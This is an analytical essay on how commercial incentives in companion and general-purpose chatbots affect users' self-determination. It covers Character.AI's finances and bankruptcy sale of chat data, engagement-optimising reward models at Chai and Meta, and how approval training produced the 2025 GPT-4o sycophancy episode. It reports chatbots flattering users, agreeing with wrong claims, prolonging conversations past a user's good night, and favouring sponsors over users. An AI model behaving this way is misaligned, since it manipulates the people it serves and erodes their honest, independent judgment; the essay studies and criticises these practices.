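# Commercial Incentives and User Self-Determination in Emotionally Supportive AI

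## What is the conflict between an operator's revenue and a user's self-determination?

Emotionally supportive AI is a loose name for chatbots that people turn to for comfort, advice and company. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, while others offer general-purpose chatbots that many users have started confiding in. Most of these companies do better when users stay longer, come back more often or pay for more. A person looking for support usually wants something else, such as to feel less alone tonight or to get over a quarrel. One conversation often serves both the company and the user. The conflict arises when it doesn't, because the company that gains from a longer conversation also decides how the chatbot talks.

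### User, operator and chatbot

A conversation with a chatbot involves three parties: the user, the chatbot and the operator, which is the company or body that runs the chatbot and decides on its training, its price and any change to it. Users know that a company runs the product, but the conversation seems to have only two parties because they write to a chatbot that has a name and a steady manner and may hold a record of what they wrote last week. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) argues that philosophers have nonetheless treated the relationship as one between two parties, asking whether a person and an AI can be friends before asking who controls the friendship.

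Lange calls the operator's hold over the chatbot "constitutive control", which combines three powers. The operator determines how the chatbot responds, through means such as training data, standing instructions and memory systems. It can also alter those responses whenever it likes, without the chatbot's consent or resistance, and it can shut the chatbot down. Outsiders influence human friendships too. An employer shapes how someone behaves at work, and a therapist may change how someone sees a friend. But their influence is partial, the person can resist it, and no outsider holds all three powers over a human friend.

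An operator controls a chatbot in this sense by setting the range within which its replies vary, without having to choose each sentence, and it can change that range. Users often pick a name and a personality for their chatbot, but only within that range. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users found overnight that it flattered them and approved of harmful ideas. OpenAI conceded that the update was "too sycophantic" (too inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and withdrew it within days. So operators do sometimes give way. But a user who disliked the new manner had to complain to the company, because she couldn't change the chatbot by complaining to it, the way she might with a friend who had turned insincere.

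The conflict of interest comes from revenue, which gives an operator a reason to use its control over the chatbot to earn more. A charity that ran a chatbot would have the same control without that reason.

### AI companions and general-purpose assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting persona, designed for a continuing relationship with the user. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, define companions by the roles they fill as friend, intimate partner or therapeutic support. Replika, one of the best known, advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares". Character.AI, where users write the characters themselves, had more than 20 million monthly users in May 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles many tasks, including emotional support. Rijo writes that an assistant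 answers a question and the session closes, while a companion raises subjects unprompted and is designed so that conversations never quite end. This difference has narrowed because assistants now also keep a memory between sessions.

In the United States, 27% of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI models (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) describes a YouGov online survey of 1,000 such users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Most of them were not on companion apps. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI (Shimabukuro, 2026). Respondents could name several products, and some may have used ChatGPT without confiding in it, but the gap is very wide.

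Muldoon and Parke leave general-purpose models out of their argument because they consider the financial incentives behind them "markedly different". If they are right, the strongest criticism applies to the products that fewer people use. Whether it also applies to general-purpose assistants depends on how their operators earn money, and above all on whether those operators profit from long, intimate use.

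### Three senses of self-determination

Self-determination here means a person's ability to run their life by reasons and values they would endorse on reflection. This definition draws on three bodies of thought, each adding something the others lack.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when their surroundings support three needs: autonomy (acting from one's own will), competence (being able to cope and get things done) and relatedness (being close to others). *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) uses the theory to sort Reddit discussions about turning to chatbots for support. It matches relatedness with companionship, competence with coping and psychological guidance, and autonomy with reflection on moral and spiritual questions. Deci and Ryan's idea of autonomy is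 broader and includes everyday choices such as going to bed. Still, the discussions show that a chatbot can support self-determination. Some users, for example, gained competence by rehearsing a difficult conversation with the chatbot first. The needs can also conflict, as when a chatbot relieves someone's loneliness every evening but leaves them less and less able to decide how to spend the evening.

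Philosophers have mostly meant more by autonomy than acting on one's desires. On a view that goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, people also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt's example is an addict who takes a drug he craves but wishes the craving did not move him. He does what he most strongly desires, but he is not self-determined, because he does not endorse that desire. The test is useful here because it does not depend on whether the behaviour looks healthy. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night passes if they would defend the habit after thinking it over.

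Both accounts can make autonomy sound like something a person achieves alone. Relational autonomy is the view that people form their values, and their ability to act on them, in relationships with others. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou start from the "relational self", whose preferences and interests develop through dealings with others rather than existing fully formed beforehand. Such a self needs emotional support from other people, so dependence alone cannot be the objection to chatbots. The more important question is how a given relationship shapes the person, and a chatbot that someone consults every night for a year has many opportunities to shape that person.

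### Decisional and discursive space

To act on reasons they endorse, people need real options. These options make up their decisional space, which covers when to stop talking, whom to turn to, what to buy, and what to keep. Suppose a user decides to cancel a companion subscription and learns that this will delete two years of conversations. She is still free to cancel, but the operator has attached a loss to that choice that has nothing to do with her reasons for leaving.

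People also need to work out which reasons they endorse, and they do much of that by talking. Discursive space is what a user can say, question and hear in a conversation, including disagreement and other points of view. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a fight with his sister and asks whether she was being unfair. If the chatbot takes his side every time, he never hears how the fight may have looked to her, even though nobody has forbidden him anything. On the relational view, this is the more serious of the two losses because it affects what he comes to want. It may also reduce his options, because a man convinced that his sister is against him will not think of ringing her.

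Having fewer options can give people more control over their lives, as when someone sets an app to lock at eleven at night. Every product also limits what people can do with it, if only because designing it involves choosing how it works. The objection is to limits that users would reject on reflection and that exist because they make the operator money.

### The critics' case

Jacob Erickson, an information scholar, calls the problem the "Fake Friend Dilemma". *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) first described it, when ChatGPT carried no advertising, and used mock-ups to show what advertising might do. Erickson prompted ChatGPT to slip sponsored suggestions into its replies to a fictional user with symptoms of depression. One reply recommended a "refreshing Pepsi" among ordinary tips on well-being. Another suggested the antidepressant Lexapro in what looked like medical advice,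 and the most extreme offered Grey Goose vodka as a quick boost. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) widened the idea to any case in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with theirs. The harms it lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

OpenAI has turned towards advertising, as Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* tested models in situations where a company's interests conflicted with the user's, and found that most models sacrificed the user's welfare in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options in the middle of a purchase in 94%. Because these were shopping tasks, the results show that models can work against the user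 when a company's incentives favor it, but not how often operators set up AI confidants to do so.

Muldoon and Parke's charge goes deeper, because it needs no advertiser. They adapt the idea of "cruel optimism" from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who meant by it an attachment to something that promises a good life and in fact stands in its way. In "cruel companionship" the promise is closeness. The argument has three steps:

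1. The product rewards intimate disclosure with constant affirmation, so that users come to rely on it to regulate their moods and find it harder to stop.
2. Only the user is vulnerable in the relationship, while the developer can change the character's personality or add new charges without asking.
3. Easy conversation with the chatbot may take the place of human company, and users may lose the habits and skills that human company demands.

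The more dependent a user becomes, the more revenue and data the company can get from them, so a developer can profit by prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox", where engagement means measured use of a product, such as messages sent or minutes spent.

The two criticisms call for different remedies. Erickson's user is mistaken about whose interests the chatbot serves, so the clear disclosure Erickson asks for would help. Disclosure does little for Muldoon and Parke's user, who may know that the companion is a commercial product and respond to it anyway. Muldoon and Parke call this an "alief", the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word for an automatic response that runs against what a person believes.

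*Cruel companionship* is a work of theory, and the third step of its argument in particular is a factual claim that only studies of users can settle. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that the dynamics they describe do not affect every user. They also combine two complaints. The one about revenue is that companies gain from attachment whether or not it benefits the user. The other is that software cannot understand or care about anyone, which would be just as true of a free chatbot with no commercial aims.

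### The operators' reply

The best answer open to operators is that people return to what helps them. Use is voluntary, and a chatbot that made its users feel worse would lose them, since they can easily switch to a rival. On this view, users returning often is the best evidence that a chatbot helps them, and an operator that tries to get them to return more is trying to serve them. Operators can also appeal to respect for users' choices. If an adult would rather talk to a chatbot at midnight than wake a friend, a critic who overrules that choice can hardly claim to be defending self-determination.

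Users' reports give this answer considerable support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 59% of those in the Elon survey who use AI for emotional or social purposes agreed that it gives them the support they need, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. The Reddit users whom Huang and colleagues studied valued a listener who was always available, did not judge and needed nothing in return. Some operators also design their products to support users' lives outside the app. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a companion that reminds people to take medication, exercise and contact other people. Dor Skuler, chief executive of its maker, Intuition Robotics, calls it "more of a cheerleader". Even Muldoon and Parke grant that operators' and users' interests partly align when people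 value the service.

The survey is weaker support than it looks because it sampled current users, which left out anyone who had tried a chatbot for comfort, found it useless or upsetting, and given up. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a separate Elon poll of AI users in general. Most were positive about their use, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. That figure could overstate or understate actual manipulation, since people may feel manipulated when they were not, and they tend not to notice manipulation that works.

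I would not rest the critics' answer on polls, though.

A user's return is evidence that the product helped only if leaving was easy and the product did not itself create the wish to come back. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, keeps returning to a drug he wishes he did not want. A person's revealed preferences, the economists' term for what their behaviour seems to show they want, can differ from their endorsed preferences, which are what they would want on reflection. An operator's records contain revealed preferences but little evidence of endorsed ones.

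A therapist who charges by the hour also has a financial interest in a client who never gets better. But the client can ask why the treatment is taking so long, and the therapist has to answer. When a user asks a chatbot the same question, the owner who has the financial interest takes no part in the conversation.

### The good-night example

Suppose a man who lives alone has been telling a chatbot about his day. At 23:30 he writes that he has to be up early and says good night. The chatbot could just wish him good night, or it could also ask a warm question about something he mentioned an hour earlier, which he would probably answer.

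The operator gains if the user continues the conversation or comes back tomorrow. How much it gains from each depends on how it charges. The user's decisional space depends on whether "good night" really ends the conversation for the evening, and his discursive space depends on what he has heard by then, such as whether anything questioned his view that his colleagues dislike him.

Suppose he answers the question, stays until midnight and returns the next evening. He may have been glad of the company and think it was worth the lost sleep. Or he may have meant to stop, and may be annoyed with himself in the morning. The operator's usage log would look the same in both cases.

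## How do operators earn money from emotional support?

When a man says good night at 23:30, the operator's financial interest in keeping him talking depends on who pays for the conversation. If he pays a monthly fee, the operator already has his money for tonight and needs him to stay subscribed next month. If an advertiser pays, another half hour of talk can bring in more money tonight. Many operators combine the two, and they may also sell extras, use what people write, or rely on investors' money for years.

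A chatbot's operator pays for computing every time the model writes a reply, whereas a social network spends almost nothing to show someone another post. An operator can therefore want long sessions or long retention (users who keep using or paying month after month) without wanting both.

Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times what they earned in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

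### Subscriptions and paid extras

A subscription earns the operator money every month until the user cancels. Character.AI, for example, sold one at $9.99 a month, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. The fee is the same however much the subscriber writes, so the most profitable subscriber in any given month is one who pays but doesn't use the product. But that subscriber is also likely to notice the charge eventually and cancel. The operator needs subscribers to care enough about the product to keep paying, and in emotional support that usually means caring about a particular character, or about a chatbot that remembers them.

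Most users of emotional support apps pay nothing, so operators have a reason to charge for the features that emotionally attached users want most.

Operators that sell extras as single purchases are rewarded for finding the moment when a user wants something enough to pay immediately. Character.AI introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. On its free tier, requesting a different reply began to cost "charms", an in-app currency that users could also earn by watching an advertisement. Users feel that charge most when they are absorbed in a conversation, which is also why it earns money then.

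### What a subscriber is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real company. Suppose a subscriber pays $15 a month and her messages cost the operator $6 in computing, which leaves a margin of $9. Churn is the share of subscribers who stop paying in a given month. If churn holds steady, the average subscriber stays for one divided by the churn, or ten months at 10% and twenty months at 5%. Her lifetime value, the total margin the operator can expect from her, is then:

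lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

| Messages | Computing per month | Margin per month | Lifetime value at 10% churn | Lifetime value at 5% churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number | $6 | $9 | $90 | $180 |
| Twice as many | $12 | $3 | $30 | $60 |

Halving churn doubles a user's value to the operator. If she sends twice as many messages and churn stays at 5%, her value falls by two-thirds, from $180 to $60.

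Longer conversations might be what keeps her subscribed, but in this example churn would have to fall from 5% to below about 1.7% for the extra messages to pay for themselves, because $3 divided by 0.0167 is again $180. The operator earns most from a user who is strongly attached but keeps conversations fairly short. It would have no financial reason to keep the man up past 23:30, provided he felt he could not do without the chatbot the next day.

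The formula leaves out app-store fees and the cost of finding new subscribers, and real churn tends to be highest in the first months. If the price of computing halves, doubling her messages cuts the margin by $3 a month instead of $6, and the operator has less reason to keep conversations short.

### Advertising

With advertising, an operator can earn more when a user writes more, because each extra message can carry an ad. If the $6 of computing pays for 600 replies a month at one cent each, and the user pays nothing but sees an ad worth 1.5 cents with every reply, the operator earns half a cent per reply, or $3 a month. If she writes twice as much, the operator earns $6, whereas under the subscription the same doubling reduced the margin by $6.

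An operator that relies on ads profits from longer conversations only while each ad earns more than the reply costs. If a reply costs one cent and its ad brings in half a cent, the operator loses half a cent on every message. The ad reduces the loss, but the operator gains more from showing more ads or better-paid ones than from another hour of conversation.

Advertisers also pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, and people who confide in a chatbot reveal a good deal about what they might buy. A man who mentions that he has slept badly since his divorce has given the operator information that mattress companies, lawyers and dating apps would pay for. How much the operator gains from that information depends on whether it uses conversations to choose which ads people see.

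### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT, and it began a test in the United States on 9 February. At launch, logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription, saw ads, while users on more expensive plans did not. OpenAI chose each ad by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation. It could also use a user's past chats and earlier responses to ads, unless the user turned this personalisation off. The ads were labelled and appeared below the answer.

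OpenAI said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, or near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Under its published advertising principles, ads would not influence answers, advertisers would see only totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI would not sell them users' data. It also said it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

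This last principle matters most here because in it OpenAI disavows the goal that advertising would otherwise reward. Users have to trust OpenAI on this, since nobody can tell from a conversation what its operator was optimising for. The ban on ads near mental health topics is easier to observe, and it should keep ads away from someone who writes about depression. But much emotional support doesn't look like a health topic. A man who asks whether his sister was being unfair may see an ad unless OpenAI's systems classify the conversation as sensitive.

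At launch, free users could also switch the ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. The offer was fair in one respect, because it showed users what the ads paid for. But people who relied on the free version for company had to choose between seeing ads and having less company.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* describes tests in which models favoured sponsors within their answers, a practice OpenAI's principles rule out. The tests do not show how faithfully OpenAI keeps its ads separate from its answers.

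### Conversation data and investors' money

Besides earning ad revenue from conversations, an operator can use them to train its models, including to increase engagement, and can in principle sell them. Both uses make personal disclosure more valuable to the operator, since a frank account of a marriage is more useful for training than a request for a recipe. Many operators promise not to sell conversations, which is an easy promise to keep while the business is healthy. But the records remain company assets and can pass to a new owner if the company is sold.

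Investors fund growth, often long before an operator makes a profit. Their money lets the operator give away conversations at a loss, and the number of users and the hours they spend then serve as evidence that revenue will come later. Koebler (2026) recounts in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google provided another $2.7 billion in 2024, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*.

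Investor funding matters to users because they become attached to a chatbot while investors are covering its costs. Once the investors stop, the operator introduces ads, charges and cheaper models. Users who leave then have to give up a relationship that began before these changes.

### Character.AI's finances

Character.AI was heavily used but could not cover the cost of that use. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the main figures from a sworn declaration that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, made to the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware on 13 October 2026. The service had about 12 million monthly active users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Adams did not specify whether that average dates from before or after the company began barring users under 18 from open-ended chats in October 2025.

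Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. The company launched advertising in mid-2025, and monthly ad revenue rose from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total revenue that August was $5.3 million, the company's highest ever, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

Computing was Character.AI's largest cost, at 45% of the total. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on Koebler's reading of the declaration, puts it at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, which was still more than it earned in its best month. It spent another $19.7 million on pay and benefits over the same period.

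Divided among 12 million users, these sums come to about 44 cents of revenue and 58 cents of computing costs per user each month. If the two-hour average held every day, an hour of use earned roughly a third of a cent in advertising and cost about one cent in computing. These are rough averages, and some of the computing probably went into training, but they suggest that Character.AI's advertising revenue did not cover its computing costs, so longer conversations meant larger losses.

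Few users paid. At $9.99 a month each, about 280,000 subscribers, or 2% of active users, would bring in $2.8 million a month. Revenue per user was also low a year earlier. Sacra estimated recurring revenue at about $30 million a year in July 2025, from roughly 20 million monthly users.

Character.AI's efforts to improve its finances changed its product. The company stopped developing its own models after its founders left, as PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* describes. It saved money by adapting freely available models and running them on cheaper chips, and it added ads and in-app purchases. Koebler calls the result "enshittification", a slang term for a company making its product worse for users to improve its finances. Users had no say in these changes, though a cheaper model can alter how a familiar character talks.

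Two hours of use a day did not save Character.AI, so the company fits poorly with the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which every extra hour of attachment makes the operator richer. Heavy use did help it attract advertisers, and in a court filing the company listed "a large and engaged user base" among its achievements. It came under pressure because it earned little relative to that use, and it responded by trying to earn more from the people already attached to it.

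The company blamed its failure on high costs, possible liability from lawsuits, and regulatory scrutiny. Families had sued over teenagers' self-harm and suicide, and the company settled several of those cases in early 2026. Koebler reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without the legal troubles, and the computing figures support this. Koebler also argues that many AI companies have similar costs, and that the larger ones survive because they keep raising money or have advertising income from elsewhere.

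### The bankruptcy auction

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 is a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, the company still had $59.4 million, enough to cover about seven months of losses, but had already lost most of its staff.

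Disney had also made the opening bid for part of the company's technology. The court approved the sale rules on 4 November and, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), set the auction for 1 December.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app itself on 14 November, one day after that company was formed. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. For about two weeks, therefore, people who had confided in the app could not find out who was offering to buy it.

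Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Reports of the price differ because they describe different sums:

- **$10 million** was its opening bid in cash. It also offered to take on some liabilities, according to Faisal (2026), in *42 States Move to Block Character.AI*.
- **$24.7 million** is the cash in its winning bid, in the account of The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).
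- **Over $32 million** is the whole winning bid, cash and "other valuable consideration" together, in the company's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The part not in cash therefore comes to a little over $7 million.
- **$20 million** is Disney's separate bid, which buys a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims. It includes neither the app nor users' chats.

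The app and the licence together would bring in over $52 million, for a company that investors had valued at $1 billion three years earlier. Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the app.

### What happens to the accounts and chats

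The buyer of the app also gets most of its users' accounts and conversations. California's attorney general says the sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to California, the records link each chat to the user's profile and include IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some of the chats are with characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

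In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, and they set nine conditions for whoever acquired the platform and its data. At the end of the month, the judge indicated that he would overrule their objections to the rules of the sale. The company then filed a template contract for buyers that contained none of the nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale. The $10 million opening deal also put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

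By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They noted that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information. They want the buyer to remain bound by the policy's commitments, and they want limits on sharing or reselling sensitive conversations, especially those of minors.

The company answered on 2 December that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs will go on running the platform, and that the data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It added that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

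The company has a point about continuity. A user who has talked to the same character for two years may well prefer a new owner to a closed app, and deleting every chat to protect her privacy would destroy what she wants to keep. Excluding minors also answers much of the states' objection, but the company can only exclude users it knows are under 18, and its records may list a teenager who gave a false date of birth as an adult.

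For adults, the sale poses a problem because the buyer is taking over a service that was losing $8–9 million a month. The cash it is paying equals about three months of those losses, so it will have to cut costs further or earn more from the same users. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to its "high safety and privacy standards", but the attorneys general are asking for something the court could enforce.

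## How does a revenue goal reach the chatbot's replies?

The operator picks a number it wants to raise, such as the share of users who come back next month, and its engineers change the chatbot until the number goes up. As a result, the chatbot may ask a man another question after he has said good night at 23:30, even though nobody at the operator decided that it should. A few operators have published their methods in enough detail to trace how the chosen number affects individual replies.

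### Chai's reward model

The clearest account comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted more users to still be using the app after thirty days. Each test of this takes thirty days, so they looked for signs of success in the conversations.

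Chai labeled chatbot replies by what users did next. One label marked a reply as engaging if the user sent a set number of further messages, and as a failure if the user stopped before that. Another marked a reply as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The app records both behaviors automatically, so Chai could build a dataset of 50 million partial conversations without paying anyone to judge them. It used this data to train a reward model, which reads a conversation and a possible next reply and estimates how likely that reply is to earn a good label.

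When a user writes, the chatbot drafts several replies and the app shows only the one with the highest score:

reply shown = argmax R(r), over the drafts r₁, r₂, …, r_N

R(r) = P(good label | r, conversation so far)

R is the reward model's score, N is the number of drafts (usually four), and "argmax" means the draft with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N selection.

Suppose the chatbot drafts four answers to the man's good night. The probabilities here are illustrative.

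| Draft | Chance that he keeps writing | Chance that he accepts the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Good night. Sleep well." | 6% | 97% |
| "Good night! I hope the early start goes smoothly." | 9% | 98% |
| "Sleep well. We can talk about work tomorrow." | 14% | 96% |
| "Good night! Did your colleague ever apologise, by the way?" | 38% | 93% |

The app shows him the question about his colleague if the reward model predicts whether he keeps writing, and the wish for a smooth start if it predicts whether he accepts the reply. Neither version contains a rule about bedtime, but labeling replies by whether the user keeps writing counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even when it is a good-night wish that gave the user exactly what he wanted.

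Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. Irvine and colleagues say in their summary that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Their detailed results support the second figure better than the first. The largest increase in length they list is 54%, from a test that also swapped in a better chatbot, and the length tests usually ran for only twelve hours. For retention, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with having none:

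| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative increases, so 30% means that 13 users stay where 10 would have stayed before. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. The model that predicted only whether users would accept a reply achieved most of the retention gain, with a margin of error that overlaps with that of the best result, and it barely lengthened conversations. Chai could therefore have kept almost as many users without pushing anyone to keep talking.

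### Engagement training since 2023

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, still compares chatbots by retention and by the average time each visitor spends. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger effort at Meta in *CharacterFlywheel*. They cover fifteen versions of the model behind the characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they say openly that Meta optimised these models for engagement.

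Meta asked paid annotators which of two replies was more engaging, trained a reward model on their answers, and then trained the chatbot to score higher on that model. It also built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to choose training examples. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% on a measure Meta calls breadth and 19.4% on one it calls depth.

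Meta tried training its general assistant, Meta AI, on the hearts that users can attach to replies. About one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because they tracked retention more closely than thumbs-up clicks did. When hearts carried too much weight in training, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" In a live test, a version trained heavily on hearts received 28% more of them, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. A version that gave hearts less weight received 9.7% more, with a smaller loss in helpfulness.

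People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which probably explains the farewells. So a chatbot trained to earn hearts might have wished the man an effusive good night, while one trained to keep people talking would have asked about his colleague.

An operator can raise retention even while conversations get shorter. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, total time spent did not change, and sessions became 19% shorter. This result is close to ideal for an operator that depends on subscription revenue.

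### How training on approval produces flattery

An operator that never trains for engagement can still end up with a sycophantic chatbot. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the operator trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. If the raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, training can make the chatbot agree habitually.

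Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the chatbot's probability of giving a reply changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol β stands for how hard the operator trains towards reward. Suppose that before training, a chatbot agrees with half of the users who are wrong about something, and that raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 55% of the time. A standard reward model will then score agreeing about 0.2 higher than correcting. If all agreeing replies score alike, and all correcting ones do too, the trained chatbot agrees with 73% of these users at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect as the number of drafts grows.

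Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and found that the models favoured agreement on only roughly 30–40% of them. Choosing from more drafts made the chatbot agree more often on those questions and correct the user more often on the rest.

Studies differ on how strongly raters prefer agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters chose, although raters also favored truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. In three large datasets, raters chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. The preference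 for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

The bias looks worse for quarrels and moral questions in one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages. When users made unfounded claims of this kind, the margin there was 23.4 points. It was 3.4 points among paid crowdworkers, and raters in a dataset built to capture diverse values leaned slightly the other way. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter. But if the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings are a poor way to train a chatbot that hears about family fights, because the person rating the reply is involved in the dispute.

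Operators can also use an AI judge instead of human raters, and the wording of its instructions matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for "supportiveness" without mentioning sycophancy, and the criteria rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". A small chatbot trained on these criteria wrongly agreed about 6 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria for the opposite quality. The researchers tested twenty values, chosen because they expected problems. Supportiveness had the largest effect, and the average was 3 points.

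### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes, this signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

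OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh their impression against the favourable results. It decided to launch, which it describes as "the wrong call". It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday.

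The postmortem mentions "usage patterns" only as something A/B tests measure. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on interviews with over 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

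So users' clicks of approval had shaped HH's manner, and a measure of whether users came back helped get it released. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI wanted the flattery. The version OpenAI restored also flattered users to some extent, since chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

A few months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users have done what they came for. It also said that the company tracks how often users return, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. HH fits that argument poorly, because users returned more often to a version that OpenAI soon judged to be bad for them. Return visits remained a target. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff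 that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message's goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

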